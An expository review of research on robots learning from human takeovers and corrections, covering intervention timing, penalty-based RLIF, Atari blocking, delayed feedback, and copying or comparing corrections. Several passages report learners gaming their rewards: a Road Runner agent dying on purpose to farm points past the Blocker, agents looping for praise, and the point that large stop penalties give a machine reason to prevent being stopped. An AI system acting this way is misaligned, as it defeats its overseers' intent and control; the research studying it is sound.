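These people were also unusually attentive. They had one robot arm to watch for about an hour and expected to earn more by watching it well. Someone supervising several robots in a warehouse would probably miss more, so not stepping in would be weaker evidence that they approved of what a robot was doing.

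### The quiet before a correction

The same laboratory has since analysed a larger dataset of 120 people, 7,435 trials and 3,585 corrections. The later papers cite the 2025 study as the source of this dataset, though that study reports only 60 people. Most of the corrections came very late. Only 876, about a quarter, came in the first 90% of the robot's planned movement, and these are the ones Wang and Fitzgerald used.

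In the other three quarters of corrected trials, people watched at least nine tenths of a movement before rejecting it. They couldn't always have acted sooner, since it is hard to see that an arm is aiming just beside a hole until it gets close. But a learner that treats each moment without a correction as approval would count almost the whole movement in these trials as approved. It is much safer to infer approval from a trial that nobody corrected at all.

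In a 2026 study of correction timing, Wang and colleagues asked which aspects of the robot's movement prompt people to step in. They trained a neural network to predict whether and when a correction would come, using seven features of the movement. These included whether the arm was heading straight for the right hole, how steady its direction was, how far it still had to go and how efficient its path was. The network predicted corrections better than one that used only efficiency, the feature Boltzmann-rational models usually rely on.

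The researchers then removed one feature at a time to see how much worse the predictions became. Whether the arm was heading straight for the right hole mattered most when they included only corrections from the first 80% or 90% of the movement. Steadiness mattered only when they added the last-moment corrections, made when the arm would normally be slowing down. Removing the remaining distance to the goal improved most of the predictions. Wang and colleagues suggest that people pay less attention to how far the arm is from the goal than to whether it is moving as they expect. These results are only a rough guide to what the overseers had in mind, because no single feature made a large difference and a feature can help a network predict corrections without being what people respond to.

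Timing can also help a robot work out where the person wants the shape to go. For each possible place, the network estimates how likely a person who wanted the shape there would be to wait until this moment and then step in. If the arm has been moving away from a hole for several seconds and the person hasn't touched it, they probably don't want the shape to go in that hole.

Wang and colleagues combined this timing evidence with where the person grabbed the arm and which way they first moved it. For corrections in the first 90% of the movement, the combination located the goal better than either kind of evidence alone. When they added the last-moment corrections, however, including timing made the estimates worse than using position and direction alone. By that stage people often grab the arm close to the right hole, so the position of their hand is already a good estimate of the goal. People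 also usually let go very near the hole, so timing added little to estimates based on where they let go.

Wang and Fitzgerald studied how a person's opinion of a robot's movement might change before they step in. Nobody can observe that opinion directly, so the researchers trained networks to assign a value to each moment of the movement under several different assumptions. One is that the value falls steadily until the person intervenes. Another is that it rises to a peak and then falls. In a third version, they ignored everything before the intervention and assumed only that the detour is better than the robot's plan at each of 30 matching points.

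The researchers left out corrections at the very end of the movement because these leave little of the plan to compare with. The steady decline best predicted when the person would step in, with an average error of about 0.9 seconds, compared with 1.2 seconds for the values learned from the detours. The detours were better for working out the goal. A model that combined the two did well on both tests, including with people whose corrections it hadn't trained on. It also did better than a model adapted from MILE, but this isn't quite a test of MILE itself, because the adapted version learns values while the original learns a policy.

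To check whether the order of the values mattered, Wang and Fitzgerald also gave the forecasting network the same values in shuffled order. Its errors rose significantly for five of the six models, the exception being the one that learned only from matching points on the detour and the plan. The network was therefore using more than the general level of the values. This doesn't refute the threshold rule, because an overseer with a threshold would react to the latest value, and shuffling hides which value that is. The forecasts cover only trials in which somebody stepped in, so they can't explain why people left the other trials alone.

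### Waiting for progress

Teegavarapu and colleagues tested the threshold rule more directly. Eight participants, all familiar with controlling robots remotely, each supervised a simulated arm as it learned each of three tasks, for 24 runs in total. They watched the arm through two camera views and took over with a joystick-like 3D mouse. The researchers separately trained a reference policy for each task and used its value estimates to score the robot's and the participants' actions.

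Takeovers differed from other moments in the robot's recent progress. In the steps before a takeover, the value of the robot's situation had typically levelled off or fallen, and this held for every participant and task. Compared with the best available action, the robot's actions scored about the same when people intervened as at other times, which suggests that people were not reacting to bad actions. Teegavarapu and colleagues compare this pattern to research on how parents decide when to take over from a child.

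They turned the finding into a rule for simulating overseers:

P(step in) = α if V(now) − V(k steps ago) < δ, and β otherwise

V is the value of the robot's situation according to the reference policy, k is how many steps back the overseer looks, and δ is how much improvement they expect in that time. The probabilities α and β come from how often the real people intervened, so the simulated overseer sometimes lets a stalled robot continue and sometimes interrupts one that is doing well. The researchers tried values of k from 1 to 32 and a range of values for δ, and chose the single setting that best predicted interventions across all the people and tasks.

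Suppose k is 10, δ is 0.05, and the robot's situation now has a value of 0.42. If the value was 0.30 ten steps ago, the robot is making progress and the overseer will probably leave it alone. If the value was 0.40, the robot has stalled and the overseer is more likely to step in. The robot's current state and action may be identical in both cases, so a rule that considers only those can't distinguish them.

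The table shows how well three rules predicted real interventions in data that the researchers had held back.

| Rule for predicting an intervention | Predicted interventions that happened | Real interventions predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Guess at random, at the real rate of intervention | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| The current action is bad | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Progress has stalled | 17.5% | 60.6% |

The progress rule was the best of the three, but in more than four out of five cases where it predicted an intervention, the person let the robot carry on. A stall makes a takeover more likely, but at any given moment of a stall people usually wait. The researchers also compared how simulated and real overseers would rank six learning methods. Simulated overseers who followed the progress rule produced the same ranking as four real people, while those who reacted to bad actions or intervened at random did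 not. This is encouraging, but the test was small.

There are other reasons for caution. Teegavarapu and colleagues write that participants intervened when they judged the robot to be unsuccessful or making too little progress. If participants were told to do this, the instructions partly determined the result. The tasks were also harmless and simulated, so getting stuck was one of the main things that could go wrong.

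The progress rule would work poorly for the mug, because its reference value is based on the best possible behaviour from now on. An arm approaching the laptop could still turn aside, so the value of its situation would hardly fall, and the rule would detect no problem until the coffee was over the keyboard. MILE handles this case better, because the owner expects the robot to keep going. People probably do both, stepping in early when they foresee damage and waiting when they expect only lost time.

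An unrelated experiment supports the idea that people wait. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people supervised a simulated robot exploring four tunnels. Each person could intervene once per tunnel by marking a place for the robot to go. Until a person intervened, the robot moved the same way for everyone, so the researchers could compare people's timing directly.

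Novices stepped in earliest, when they saw obvious signs of trouble, such as the robot stopping or getting close to a wall. People with more experience waited longer to give the robot time to recover. One participant waited 10 to 20 seconds when the robot was stuck against a wall, because it sometimes freed itself in that time. So an experienced operator who does nothing about a stuck robot may well have noticed the problem and decided to wait. A learning system that treated this inaction as approval would learn that getting stuck is acceptable.

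Jiang and colleagues then continued the simulation to see whether the interventions had helped. The robot explored more of the tunnels after interventions by intermediate and experienced people than it did alone. It did not explore significantly more after interventions by novices, and some of these made it explore less. In one tunnel, the robot did better by itself than with human help. The novices were as confident in their interventions as the experienced operators, although only 19 of the 27 people gave usable ratings. Only five of the operators were experienced, so the comparison between groups is rather uncertain.

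### What people do once they take over

People who step in for a good reason may still not do the task especially well. Teegavarapu and colleagues measured this by estimating how many steps the robot would still need to reach the goal after the person's action, compared with the best action from the same state. A perfect score is 1, which the reference policy gets by definition. Ordinary human demonstrations averaged 1.91, and actions during interventions averaged 3.16. People often take over in awkward positions, but that can't fully explain the worse score during interventions, because each action is compared with the best one from the same state.

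In 83% of interventions, the robot moved toward its goal more slowly than it would have under the reference policy, and in 30% it ended up further from the goal than when the person took over. Measured by progress toward the goal, the person's action was better than the robot's in 52% to 70% of cases, depending on the participant. The robot's was at least as good in the other 30% to 48%.

Some of these actions may have been different rather than worse. People often used a different solution from the one the robot finally learned, such as grasping an object from the left when the robot came to prefer the right. Both the people and the final policies succeeded about 70 to 80% of the time. But the reference policy had also settled on its own way of doing each task, and it may underestimate the value of states that belong to a different approach. A person setting up a grasp from the left could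 then appear to be wasting time. Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore designed their learning method, Q-OIL, to use corrections mainly as suggestions about what to try.

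## Should an intervention be read as a penalty?

If people's corrections are often clumsy, a learner could ignore what they do after taking over and learn only from the fact that they took over. This is the idea behind RLIF, the penalty method of Luo and colleagues. They argue that for many problems, noticing a mistake is easier than correcting it well. Someone who struggles to steer a peg into a tight hole can still see that the robot is about to miss.

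In RLIF, the robot acts until the person steps in. The software gives the last step before the intervention a reward of −1 and every other step a reward of zero. The person may control the robot for a few steps before handing it back, and the software stores those steps too. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the policy on everything stored so far, and the robot tries again.

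The −1 is assigned to a single step, but reinforcement learning spreads its effect to earlier steps. Suppose rewards lose a tenth of their weight with each step of delay, and the owner pushes the arm away from the laptop. The value is −1 at the step just before the push, −0.9 one step earlier, and about −0.35 ten steps earlier. If the arm could have turned aside at that earliest point and carried on undisturbed, turning would have had a value of zero, so the learner comes to prefer the early turn even if nobody ever demonstrated it.

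### What RLIF promises and what it achieved

Reading an intervention as a penalty works only if interventions tend to follow bad actions. In their proofs and simulations, Luo and colleagues use a version of the threshold rule. The overseer steps in with a high probability, such as 0.95, if their own action would be better than the robot's by more than a set margin, and with probability 0.05 otherwise. The overseer may judge the actions by the standards of a policy much better than their own, like a football fan who can spot a bad pass but couldn't play a good one.

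Luo and colleagues prove a limit on how far the trained robot can fall short of the best possible policy:

shortfall ≤ the smaller of (shortfall of the person's own policy, shortfall of the policy they judge by) + allowance

The allowance covers mistakes too small to trigger an intervention. It grows with the overseer's margin, how often the robot acts differently from those two policies, and the task's time horizon. For methods that copy the person, the corresponding limit includes only the shortfall of the person's own policy.

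Suppose the best policy scores 100, the person's own policy scores 40, and the policy they judge by scores 90. The limit on the robot's shortfall from the best policy is 60 plus an allowance if it learns by copying, and 10 plus an allowance if it learns by RLIF. But the proof assumes that the person's own policy would bring on no interventions. A robot that copied the person exactly would therefore collect no penalties and count as fully trained, with a shortfall of 60. The RLIF limit holds for that robot only if the allowance is at least 50. The theory therefore leaves room for the robot to surpass the person but doesn't guarantee it, and the case for RLIF rests mainly on experiments.

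Luo and colleagues ran simulations in which a robot hand turned a pen and two simplified bodies walked or hopped. They deliberately made some of the simulated overseers very bad at the task. The table shows the results with the worst overseers, on a scale where a good reference policy scores 100.

| Task | Overseer's own score | RLIF, stepping in after bad actions | RLIF, stepping in at random | Copying the overseer |
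|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen | about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walking | about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopping | about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

With informative interventions, RLIF scored far higher than the overseer in all three tasks. Copying also beat the overseer at turning the pen and at hopping, but by much less. RLIF's advantage was smaller with the best overseers, and in the walking task one version of copying scored slightly higher than RLIF (113 against 109). With random interventions, the learner still scored 75 at hopping, which is odd because penalties at random moments contain no information about how to hop. Something else must have helped, perhaps the data it started with or the steps the overseer controlled.

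These simulated overseers followed the threshold rule that the method assumes. When Luo and colleagues made the overseers' estimates of value less accurate, the trained policies got worse. They also tested RLIF with a human operator and a real robot arm. After six rounds and about 20 minutes, the arm succeeded every time at inserting a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. After seven rounds, it unfolded a cloth with 95% success.

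So real interventions can be informative enough, at least from an operator paying attention to one short task, but they don't follow the threshold rule very closely. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that the robot's action was often at least as good as the person's, and RLIF would still give the robot a −1 in those cases.

### Blocking and penalties in video games

In an earlier paper, *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested penalties together with a stronger safeguard. They wanted a machine to learn by trial and error without ever causing a catastrophe. A person watched it play a slowed-down Atari game and blocked any catastrophic action before it took effect. The software substituted a safe action and penalized the machine. After about four and a half hours, the researchers trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions and take over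 the blocking.

The researchers chose the catastrophes themselves. In Pong, the machine wasn't allowed to move its paddle near the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders it wasn't allowed to shoot its own barriers. It learned to play both games well without any catastrophes. In Road Runner, where the catastrophe was dying on the first level, blocking reduced deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame but didn't eliminate them.

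Road Runner was harder partly because the machine could earn more points by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, the machine learned another way, going to the top right corner of the screen and waiting for the coyote to kill it. The Blocker's training data had included nothing like this, and it did not intervene. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in that data, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

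Saunders and colleagues also tried penalties without blocking, which is closer to the penalty reading. These machines caused far fewer catastrophes than machines without oversight, but in all three games some catastrophes continued. In Pong, the researchers traced this to forgetting. Once the machine had learned to stay away from the bottom of the screen, it received no more penalties there, and its avoidance weakened as it learned other things. Its probability of choosing the forbidden action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. When the researchers switched off learning and made the machine always choose its most probable action, it stopped attempting the forbidden one.

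RLIF may suffer less from this because it keeps all the old records, including the penalised ones. But any learner that depends on interventions gets less evidence as it improves. Saunders and colleagues put this as a formula for the overseer's time:

time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training

For Pong, this was 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about four and a half hours. Once the machine had learned to avoid the catastrophe, it attempted it only about once in 100,000 observations, so collecting 120 examples would then take about 110 days of watching.

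### Which step gets the blame?

Saunders and colleagues used only catastrophes that the machine could still avoid at the last moment, but many mistakes can't be avoided that late. They point out that when a player loses a point in Pong, the critical error may have come hundreds of frames earlier. People also take time to react. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) reports that human feedback typically comes 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event it is about. If a robot makes ten decisions a second, a half-second delay puts the penalty five steps late.

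Suppose the mug's owner sees the arm swing towards the laptop and reaches out to push it. By the time their hand arrives, the arm has begun to turn away. RLIF assigns the −1 to the turn. The earlier swing also loses value because it led to the penalty, so the penalty still partly discourages the mistake. But it also trains the learner to avoid turning away, and the learner can correct this only if it meets the same situation again and nobody intervenes.

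Pronovost and colleagues tested this in simulation by delaying every intervention until a fixed number of steps after the overseer's criterion was met. RLIF's performance deteriorated, while their own method, which treats interventions as constraints, maintained its performance. Their method also did consistently better than RLIF when they added random false alarms and missed interventions.

A fixed reaction time is easy to correct for, because a designer who knows it can shift the blame back by that amount. Longer delays vary, since an overseer may be distracted or may wait to see whether the robot recovers. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, found that late interventions are less useful even to a learner that copies the person. They trained a simulated humanoid on datasets of equal size with different average delays. It earned a reward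 of 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with average delays and 3,343 with long ones. When the overseer steps in late, the learner gets examples of escaping a near-crash but not of avoiding one.

As a remedy, Zhu and colleagues tried marking all 30 steps before an intervention as bad, but this worked poorly, presumably because many of those steps were harmless. Their own method compares stretches of behaviour. It assumes that the overseer adds up the robot's errors over the last 30 steps and intervenes when the total passes a threshold, which is higher when the overseer is distracted. After each intervention, the overseer rates how late it was on a four-point scale, from a minor mistake to a crash they could no longer prevent.

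The software then learns a cost for each action. It requires a stretch that triggered an intervention to have a higher total cost than stretches that didn't, provided the overseer was watching at least as closely during those. Because only totals are compared, the software doesn't have to attribute the intervention to a single step. A swerve that often precedes interventions should end up with a high cost, while a harmless step should end up with a low one if it also appears in many undisturbed stretches. The policy copies the person's actions where it has them and avoids high-cost actions elsewhere.

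In simulated motorway runs with human overseers, the car crashed or left the road 34% of the time with Zhu and colleagues' method, compared with 85% for the copying method of Kelly and colleagues. The figures were 24% and 36% on a roundabout, and 40% and 45% at a junction. The method depends on the overseers' ratings, and when Zhu and colleagues replaced these with cruder labels, the motorway figure rose to 58%. They had also asked the overseers to become more tolerant as training went on, so their instructions caused some of the delays. They didn't compare their method with RLIF, so the experiment doesn't show how much better their method assigns blame than a single −1 does.

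*Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026) describes a method that trains large robot models using whether each attempt at a task succeeded. If a person takes over halfway and the attempt succeeds, a simple learner would credit the robot's steps before the takeover, including the ones that caused the trouble. If the attempt fails, the learner would penalise the person's actions. This method therefore applies the result only to what the robot does after it regains control. It uses the person's actions as examples to copy, and gives the steps before the takeover neither credit nor blame for the result.

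### Do people mean it as a penalty?

Even a well-placed penalty could mislead a learner if the person meant something else by it. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) tested this with praise and blame in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, contrasting two ideas about how people teach. One is that people set up incentives so that a learner who maximizes reward will end up doing the right thing. The other is that they comment on each action, using rewards to mean "right" and punishments to mean "wrong".

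The two ideas predict the same feedback for a single action, but different feedback when the learner can go back and repeat a step. Suppose an owner gives a dog a biscuit for every step along the path to the house. If the dog takes the biscuits as comments on its steps, it will learn the route and go in, but if it wants as many biscuits as possible, it will walk towards the house, go back and walk towards it again. An owner who was thinking about incentives would prevent this, either by saving the biscuit for the doorstep or by penalising the dog for turning back.

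The researchers built this into a small computer game with nine tiles. The dog starts at the bottom left and has to reach the house at the top right by going up twice and then right twice. It must avoid the four tiles at the bottom right, which are garden. The loop up, up, right, down, down, left takes the dog along the path and back to the start through the garden. An owner who gives +1 for each good step, including leaving the garden, and −1 for each step onto a garden tile would give the dog a total of +2 per lap.

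In the first experiment, 39 people each rated 24 single moves by different dogs, on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1). On average, their ratings for the loop added up to +1.20. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, found that 36 of the 39 people had created at least one profitable loop. The analysis used each person's own opinion of which treats would make up for which punishments, so the result doesn't depend on the scale being exact. In a follow-up with 80 people, the results were almost the same whether the scale used physical rewards and punishments or only praise and scolding.

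Not all the ratings fit the second idea neatly. About 15 people rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded almost any step onto the path, including steps in the wrong direction, which makes it even easier for the dog to collect reward by walking back and forth.

People might stop giving these loops a positive total reward once the dog has learned the route. In one version, 37 people trained a dog that the researchers had programmed to improve over several days, and on the last day it walked the loop. The total reward for the loop was still positive, at +0.67. In a longer version, the dog performed perfectly for seven days before walking the loop, and the average total fell to +0.19, which was not significantly different from zero. So people reduce their rewards as the dog improves, although they were still rewarding correct steps on the way to the house.

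The final experiments had three versions, each with 180 people training real learning algorithms. Four of the six algorithms tried to collect as much reward as possible, and two treated feedback as evidence about which behaviour the teacher wanted. People taught both kinds to stay on the path, but the reward-collecting learners often walked back and forth until the day ended, while the others learned to go into the house. Simulated teachers that used proper incentives could train all six, so the task wasn't too hard for the reward collectors.

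People did not give the reward-collecting algorithms less reward when the algorithms started looping. In one version, people gave slightly more reward to the algorithms that planned ahead, which were the best at exploiting it. Broadly, the better an algorithm was at collecting reward, the worse people were at training it. The results were similar when the learner was a pretend four-year-old instead of a dog.

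The same group has studied punishment between people. *Punishment* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2020) reports four experiments, which found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it gets the message across. In some situations, people preferred the harmless kind. These are expectations about how others will respond, so they don't show that harmless punishments work as well, but they do suggest that people see harm as only part of what makes a punishment effective.

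If feedback is information, its effects should also continue after the feedback stops. In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) describe a student whose mentor praises him for short, clear sentences, and who keeps writing that way after the mentor stops reading his work. A learner that cared only about the praise would have no reason to continue. Similarly, a robot trained with RLIF that kept learning after its overseer left would have no reason to keep avoiding what had brought interventions, because no behaviour would be penalised any more.

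### Feedback that depends on the learner

The dog experiments point to another difficulty, which is that people's standards change as the learner improves. MacGlashan and colleagues had people train a virtual dog that was bad, all right or good at reaching a goal without crossing forbidden tiles. After two rounds of its usual behaviour, every dog took the same safe but roundabout route. On a scale from −50 to 50, people gave the first step of this route an average of +9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been all right, and −10.8 if it had been good.

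A fixed reward function can't produce this pattern, because the action was the same each time. MacGlashan and colleagues model the feedback as the action's *advantage*, which is its value minus the value of what the learner usually does. For the mug's owner who cares a great deal about the laptop, the rewards are −7 for the route over it, −4 for the route past its edge and −3 for the route well clear of it. The route past the edge has an advantage of +3 if the robot usually goes over the laptop, but −1 if it usually keeps well clear. As the robot adopts a good route, that route's advantage shrinks to zero, which would explain why people give less praise over time.

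Their algorithm, COACH, uses the feedback directly to make recent actions more or less likely. It doesn't add up the feedback it expects to receive later, which removes the incentive to walk in circles for praise. It also shifts each piece of feedback back by about 0.2 seconds to allow for reaction time. One of the researchers used it to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes each. An older algorithm that assumed fixed standards learned only three of them and tended to forget earlier lessons. There was only one trainer, an expert, so this is more a demonstration than a test.

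Takeovers may also depend on the robot's track record. Wang and colleagues found that people often corrected a strong robot earlier than a weak one. If so, an owner might tolerate the middle route from a poor robot and later correct a better robot for taking it. RLIF would store a 0 for the first and a −1 for the second, as if the same standard applied to both. Dropping the older data would remove the conflict but could bring back the forgetting that Saunders and colleagues saw in Pong.

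### How much of this applies to takeovers?

In the experiments on praise and blame, people rated every step of a virtual learner and had no other way to influence it. An overseer who grabs a robot arm can immediately change what happens. A safety driver who brakes before a collision wants to avoid the collision, and may not be trying to punish or teach the car. So these studies don't show that people mean their takeovers as messages.

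The loops don't carry over directly either. RLIF never gives a reward above zero, so a robot can't gain reward by going back and forth. But it isn't penalized for doing so unless someone steps in. An arm that hovers at the edge of the desk scores zero, the same as an arm that delivers the coffee. The simulated lander that stayed away from the ground exploited the same loophole. If overseers get impatient and step in when progress stalls, hovering will bring penalties too.

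RLIF can learn from interventions even if people don't intend them as penalties, as long as people intervene more often after bad actions than after good ones. However, the psychological studies undermine the assumption that a person will adjust their feedback when a learner exploits it, so a designer can't count on the overseer to notice such a loophole and close it.

### When there is only a stop

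Reading an intervention as a penalty is most useful when the overseer can only stop the system. A stop gives the learner no actions to copy, and the overseer may not know how to do the task better. Luo and colleagues cite a navigation robot by Kahn and colleagues (2020) that learned to predict where its user would stop it and then avoided those places. This method doesn't require a theory of why the user stopped the robot, and a fairly simple model can learn to make these predictions from logs the developers probably already have.

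Treating an intervention as a penalty works best if people stop the machine promptly and it has some other reason to do its job. The machines that Saunders and colleagues trained also received points from the game, so they scored less if they played badly to avoid being stopped. The designer must then decide how many points to deduct for each stop. In Pong and Road Runner, Saunders and colleagues made the penalty larger than anything the machine could earn in a game, so that it could never gain by causing a catastrophe. With a smaller penalty, a machine may accept being stopped if that lets it score higher, while a larger penalty gives it more reason to prevent people from stopping it.

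## Should the correction be read as a demonstration?

A learner that only counts penalties ignores what the person did after taking over. But the owner who pushes the mug round the laptop has shown the robot a usable route, which the robot could copy. Copying corrections became standard well before anyone proposed RLIF. It started as a remedy for a problem with ordinary demonstrations.

### Why perfect demonstrations are not enough

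The simplest way to teach by example is *behavioural cloning*. The robot trains on recordings of a person doing the task well several times, and learns to predict the person's action in each state. The recordings contain only states that a competent person gets into, so when the robot makes a small error and leaves the recorded path, it has fewer examples to go on. Its next action is therefore likely to be worse, and it drifts further.

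Suppose a robot has a 1% chance of leaving the path at each step and never returns. On average, it will be lost for about 2 steps of a 20-step task and about 7 steps of a 40-step task. If it had learned to get back within one step, the averages would be 0.2 and 0.4.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a solution called DAgger in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). The robot chooses some of the actions itself, so it makes its own mistakes and reaches the states they lead to. The expert gives the right action for each of those states, the software adds these examples to the training data, and the robot trains again. DAgger did better than earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game, where the expert was human, and at playing Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program.

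A program can supply the right action in any state, but people find this harder. As Kelly and colleagues explain, DAgger uses a weighted coin toss at every step to decide whether the car follows the expert or the robot. If the robot is always in control, the person is turning a steering wheel that does nothing. If control switches back and forth, the car seems to respond late, and people tend to overcorrect. Human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger) avoids these problems by letting the person decide when to take over and giving them full control until they hand it back.

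Kelly and colleagues compared HG-DAgger with DAgger and plain behavioural cloning on a two-lane road where the car had to weave between parked cars. Every method started from the same policy, trained on 10,000 recorded driver actions, and collected up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulated tests on eight road layouts, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than the other two, judged by how often the car crashed or left the road. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the policy controlled the car more of the time. Kelly and colleagues suspect this happened because the driver's labels were getting worse.

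HG-DAgger's training data contains complete drives, which show how to do the task, and recoveries, which show how to get back to doing it.

### Copying in large robot models

Developers now use the same kind of correction to improve *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes one from the company Physical Intelligence. The researchers first trained it on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, then improved it on particular tasks using its own attempts and the corrections people made during those attempts.

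The robot's own attempts include mistakes, so it shouldn't copy everything. A second network estimates how many more steps the robot needs to finish the task. The software uses these estimates to mark each action as better or worse than expected, and the model trains on all the actions, with the mark as an extra input. After training, the software sets the mark to "better" so that the model produces good actions. On some of the hardest tasks, the full method more than doubled the robot's rate of completing tasks and roughly halved its failures. One robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping. These results don't show how much the corrections contributed, since the model also learned from the robot's own attempts.

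*Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts this recipe to a humanoid robot for shops and treats every human correction as a demonstration. The software marks each correction as good, so the robot learns to repeat it even if the second network estimates that it set the task back. This is reasonable if the operators are very skilled, but it would be riskier with people like the participants in Teegavarapu and colleagues' study, whose actions were often no better than the robot's.

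### Learning the recovery

People who step in late, such as a safety driver who brakes at the last moment, mostly show the robot how to recover. If the robot treats these corrections as demonstrations, it may also make recovery movements when it has nothing to recover from.

In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured this with a real robot arm on four tasks, including folding a towel and putting a lemon in a drawer. For late corrections, the operator watched the arm and took over when an error happened or looked likely. For early corrections, the operator wore a headset that showed the arm's planned path for the next 1.5 seconds, and took over before the error.

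The researchers then trained some robots to copy late corrections and others to copy early ones, and counted unnecessary recoveries in 120 successful runs for each group. The robots that copied late corrections made 214, and those that copied early corrections made 21.

However, robots that copied early corrections were not much more successful than robots that copied late ones. Among robots trained with the fewest initial demonstrations, average success across the four tasks was 37% with late corrections and 40% with early ones. When Jiang and colleagues mixed the two kinds, the average rose to 52%. Each average covers only 100 runs, but it seems that a robot should learn both how to avoid errors and how to recover from them, so the recoveries are probably worth keeping.

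The other problem with copying is that people perform worse when they intervene than when they demonstrate, as Teegavarapu and colleagues found. If people use a different strategy from the robot's, such as grasping from the other side, a robot that copies them may learn a mixture of the two strategies.

Teegavarapu and colleagues also tested several learning methods with simulated overseers of different abilities. When the overseer always succeeded at the task, HG-DAgger was competitive with the best methods. HG-DAgger and the other existing methods performed worse as the overseers became less capable.

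### Better than what it replaced

A more cautious learner could assume only that the correction was better than what the robot was going to do. This is the "B better than A" assumption in the mug example. Mehta and Losey use it to train a neural network that assigns a reward R to any stretch of movement:

P(correction is better than x) = exp(R(correction)) ÷ (exp(R(correction)) + exp(R(x)))

Here x is the part of the robot's path that the person replaced. Training adjusts the network to make this probability high. The network learns rewards directly from the robot's states, so the designer doesn't need to list the features that might matter.

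Mehta and Losey then add a second set of comparisons, in which x is a slightly distorted version of the person's own correction. These require a much stronger assumption, that the correction was better than anything similar. Suppose the owner pushes the mug 20 centimetres to the side. The original comparison implies that 20 centimetres is better than none, while the additional ones imply that it is also better than 18 or 22. If the owner wanted 25 but found the arm heavy, the original comparison is still correct, but the one with 22 is wrong. Adding these comparisons therefore comes close to treating the correction as a demonstration again.

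Fifteen people, five for each of three tasks, taught a robot arm with the new method and three others, giving six pieces of feedback with each. The new method did significantly better than two older methods on all three tasks, but significantly better than copying on only one, keeping the arm away from the person. The comparison with copying wasn't really a test of how to interpret corrections, because after two demonstrations the robot using the copying method was still so far off that people chose to demonstrate the whole task again rather than correct it.

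Jiang and colleagues compare the person's movements with the robot's plans more directly. While the operator controls the arm, their software keeps computing what the robot's policy would do next, so each stretch of human control can be paired with a plan that starts from the same state. This avoids comparing a long takeover with a plan that no longer applies. The robot then learns to favour the person's movements over its own plans, while continuing to copy the original demonstrations.

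The table shows how often the robots succeeded at the whole task, with 25 runs for each task and method.

| Task | Copying late corrections | Comparing late corrections | Copying early corrections | Comparing early corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up a banana | 56% | 48% | 56% | 56% |
| Folding a towel | 48% | 36% | 40% | 68% |
| Cooking a carrot | 24% | 24% | 28% | 52% |
| Putting a lemon in a drawer | 20% | 16% | 36% | 40% |
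| Average | 37% | 31% | 40% | 54% |

Comparison was clearly better than copying with early corrections, but slightly worse with late ones. With a mixture of early and late corrections, comparison's average success fell to 12%, while copying reached 52%. Jiang and colleagues don't explain this drop. Their headline result, an increase from 44% to 70% across all amounts of initial training, is for copying late corrections against comparing early ones, so both the method and the timing differ. In the setting shown in the table, copying the mixture did almost as well as the best version of their own method.

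### One correction, several predicted states

If the person always steps in before the robot reaches a dangerous state, the robot never gets an example of what to do there. Cai and colleagues try to fill this gap by extending each correction to predicted states. If a car is drifting right towards an obstacle and the person steers left, the software records that steering left is better than steering right in each of the next few states the car would have reached.

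They prove a limit on how much worse than the person the trained car can be. Leaving out constants, and under some mathematical conditions, it is:

shortfall ≤ √(training error + label error) + state mismatch

The training error is how much worse the policy fits the recorded comparisons than the person's own policy would. The label error arises because the person might have acted differently in the predicted states. The state mismatch is the difference between the states in the comparisons and the ones the car visits. Predicting further ahead reduces the mismatch but increases the label error. In the driving simulator, extending each correction over four steps, or about 0.4 seconds, worked best.

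Five students with driving licences tested the method in the simulator. After 10,000 training steps, 2,900 of them controlled by people, the car succeeded in 76% of test drives. The best competing method, PVP, which learns to assign higher value to the person's actions than to the robot's, reached 46%.

Cai and colleagues also removed parts of their method to see which mattered, using a trained driving program in place of the person. The full method succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 42% for copying alone and 4% for comparisons alone. Comparisons constrain the policy very little, so it also needs some examples of good driving. For example, a policy that steers left 2% of the time, steers right 0.01% of the time and does something else the rest of the time still satisfies "left is better than right".

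So this method still relies on the quality of the correction, because it copies the person's action and applies it to states the person never saw. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the person always knows and demonstrates the best action, and that they tested the method only in simulation.

### Learning only the difference

A robot that needs correcting may still be doing most things right. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *MEREQ*, use this to reduce how much the person has to teach. They write the person's reward function as a sum:

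person's reward = reward behind the prior policy + difference

MEReQ learns only the difference between the prior policy's reward function and the person's. In one task, a car on a three-lane motorway already avoids collisions and drives fast, but the person also wants it to stay in the right-hand lane. A learner that inferred the person's whole reward function would have to work out from the interventions that crashes are bad. MEReQ keeps the prior policy's collision avoidance and learns how much the right-hand lane matters to the person.

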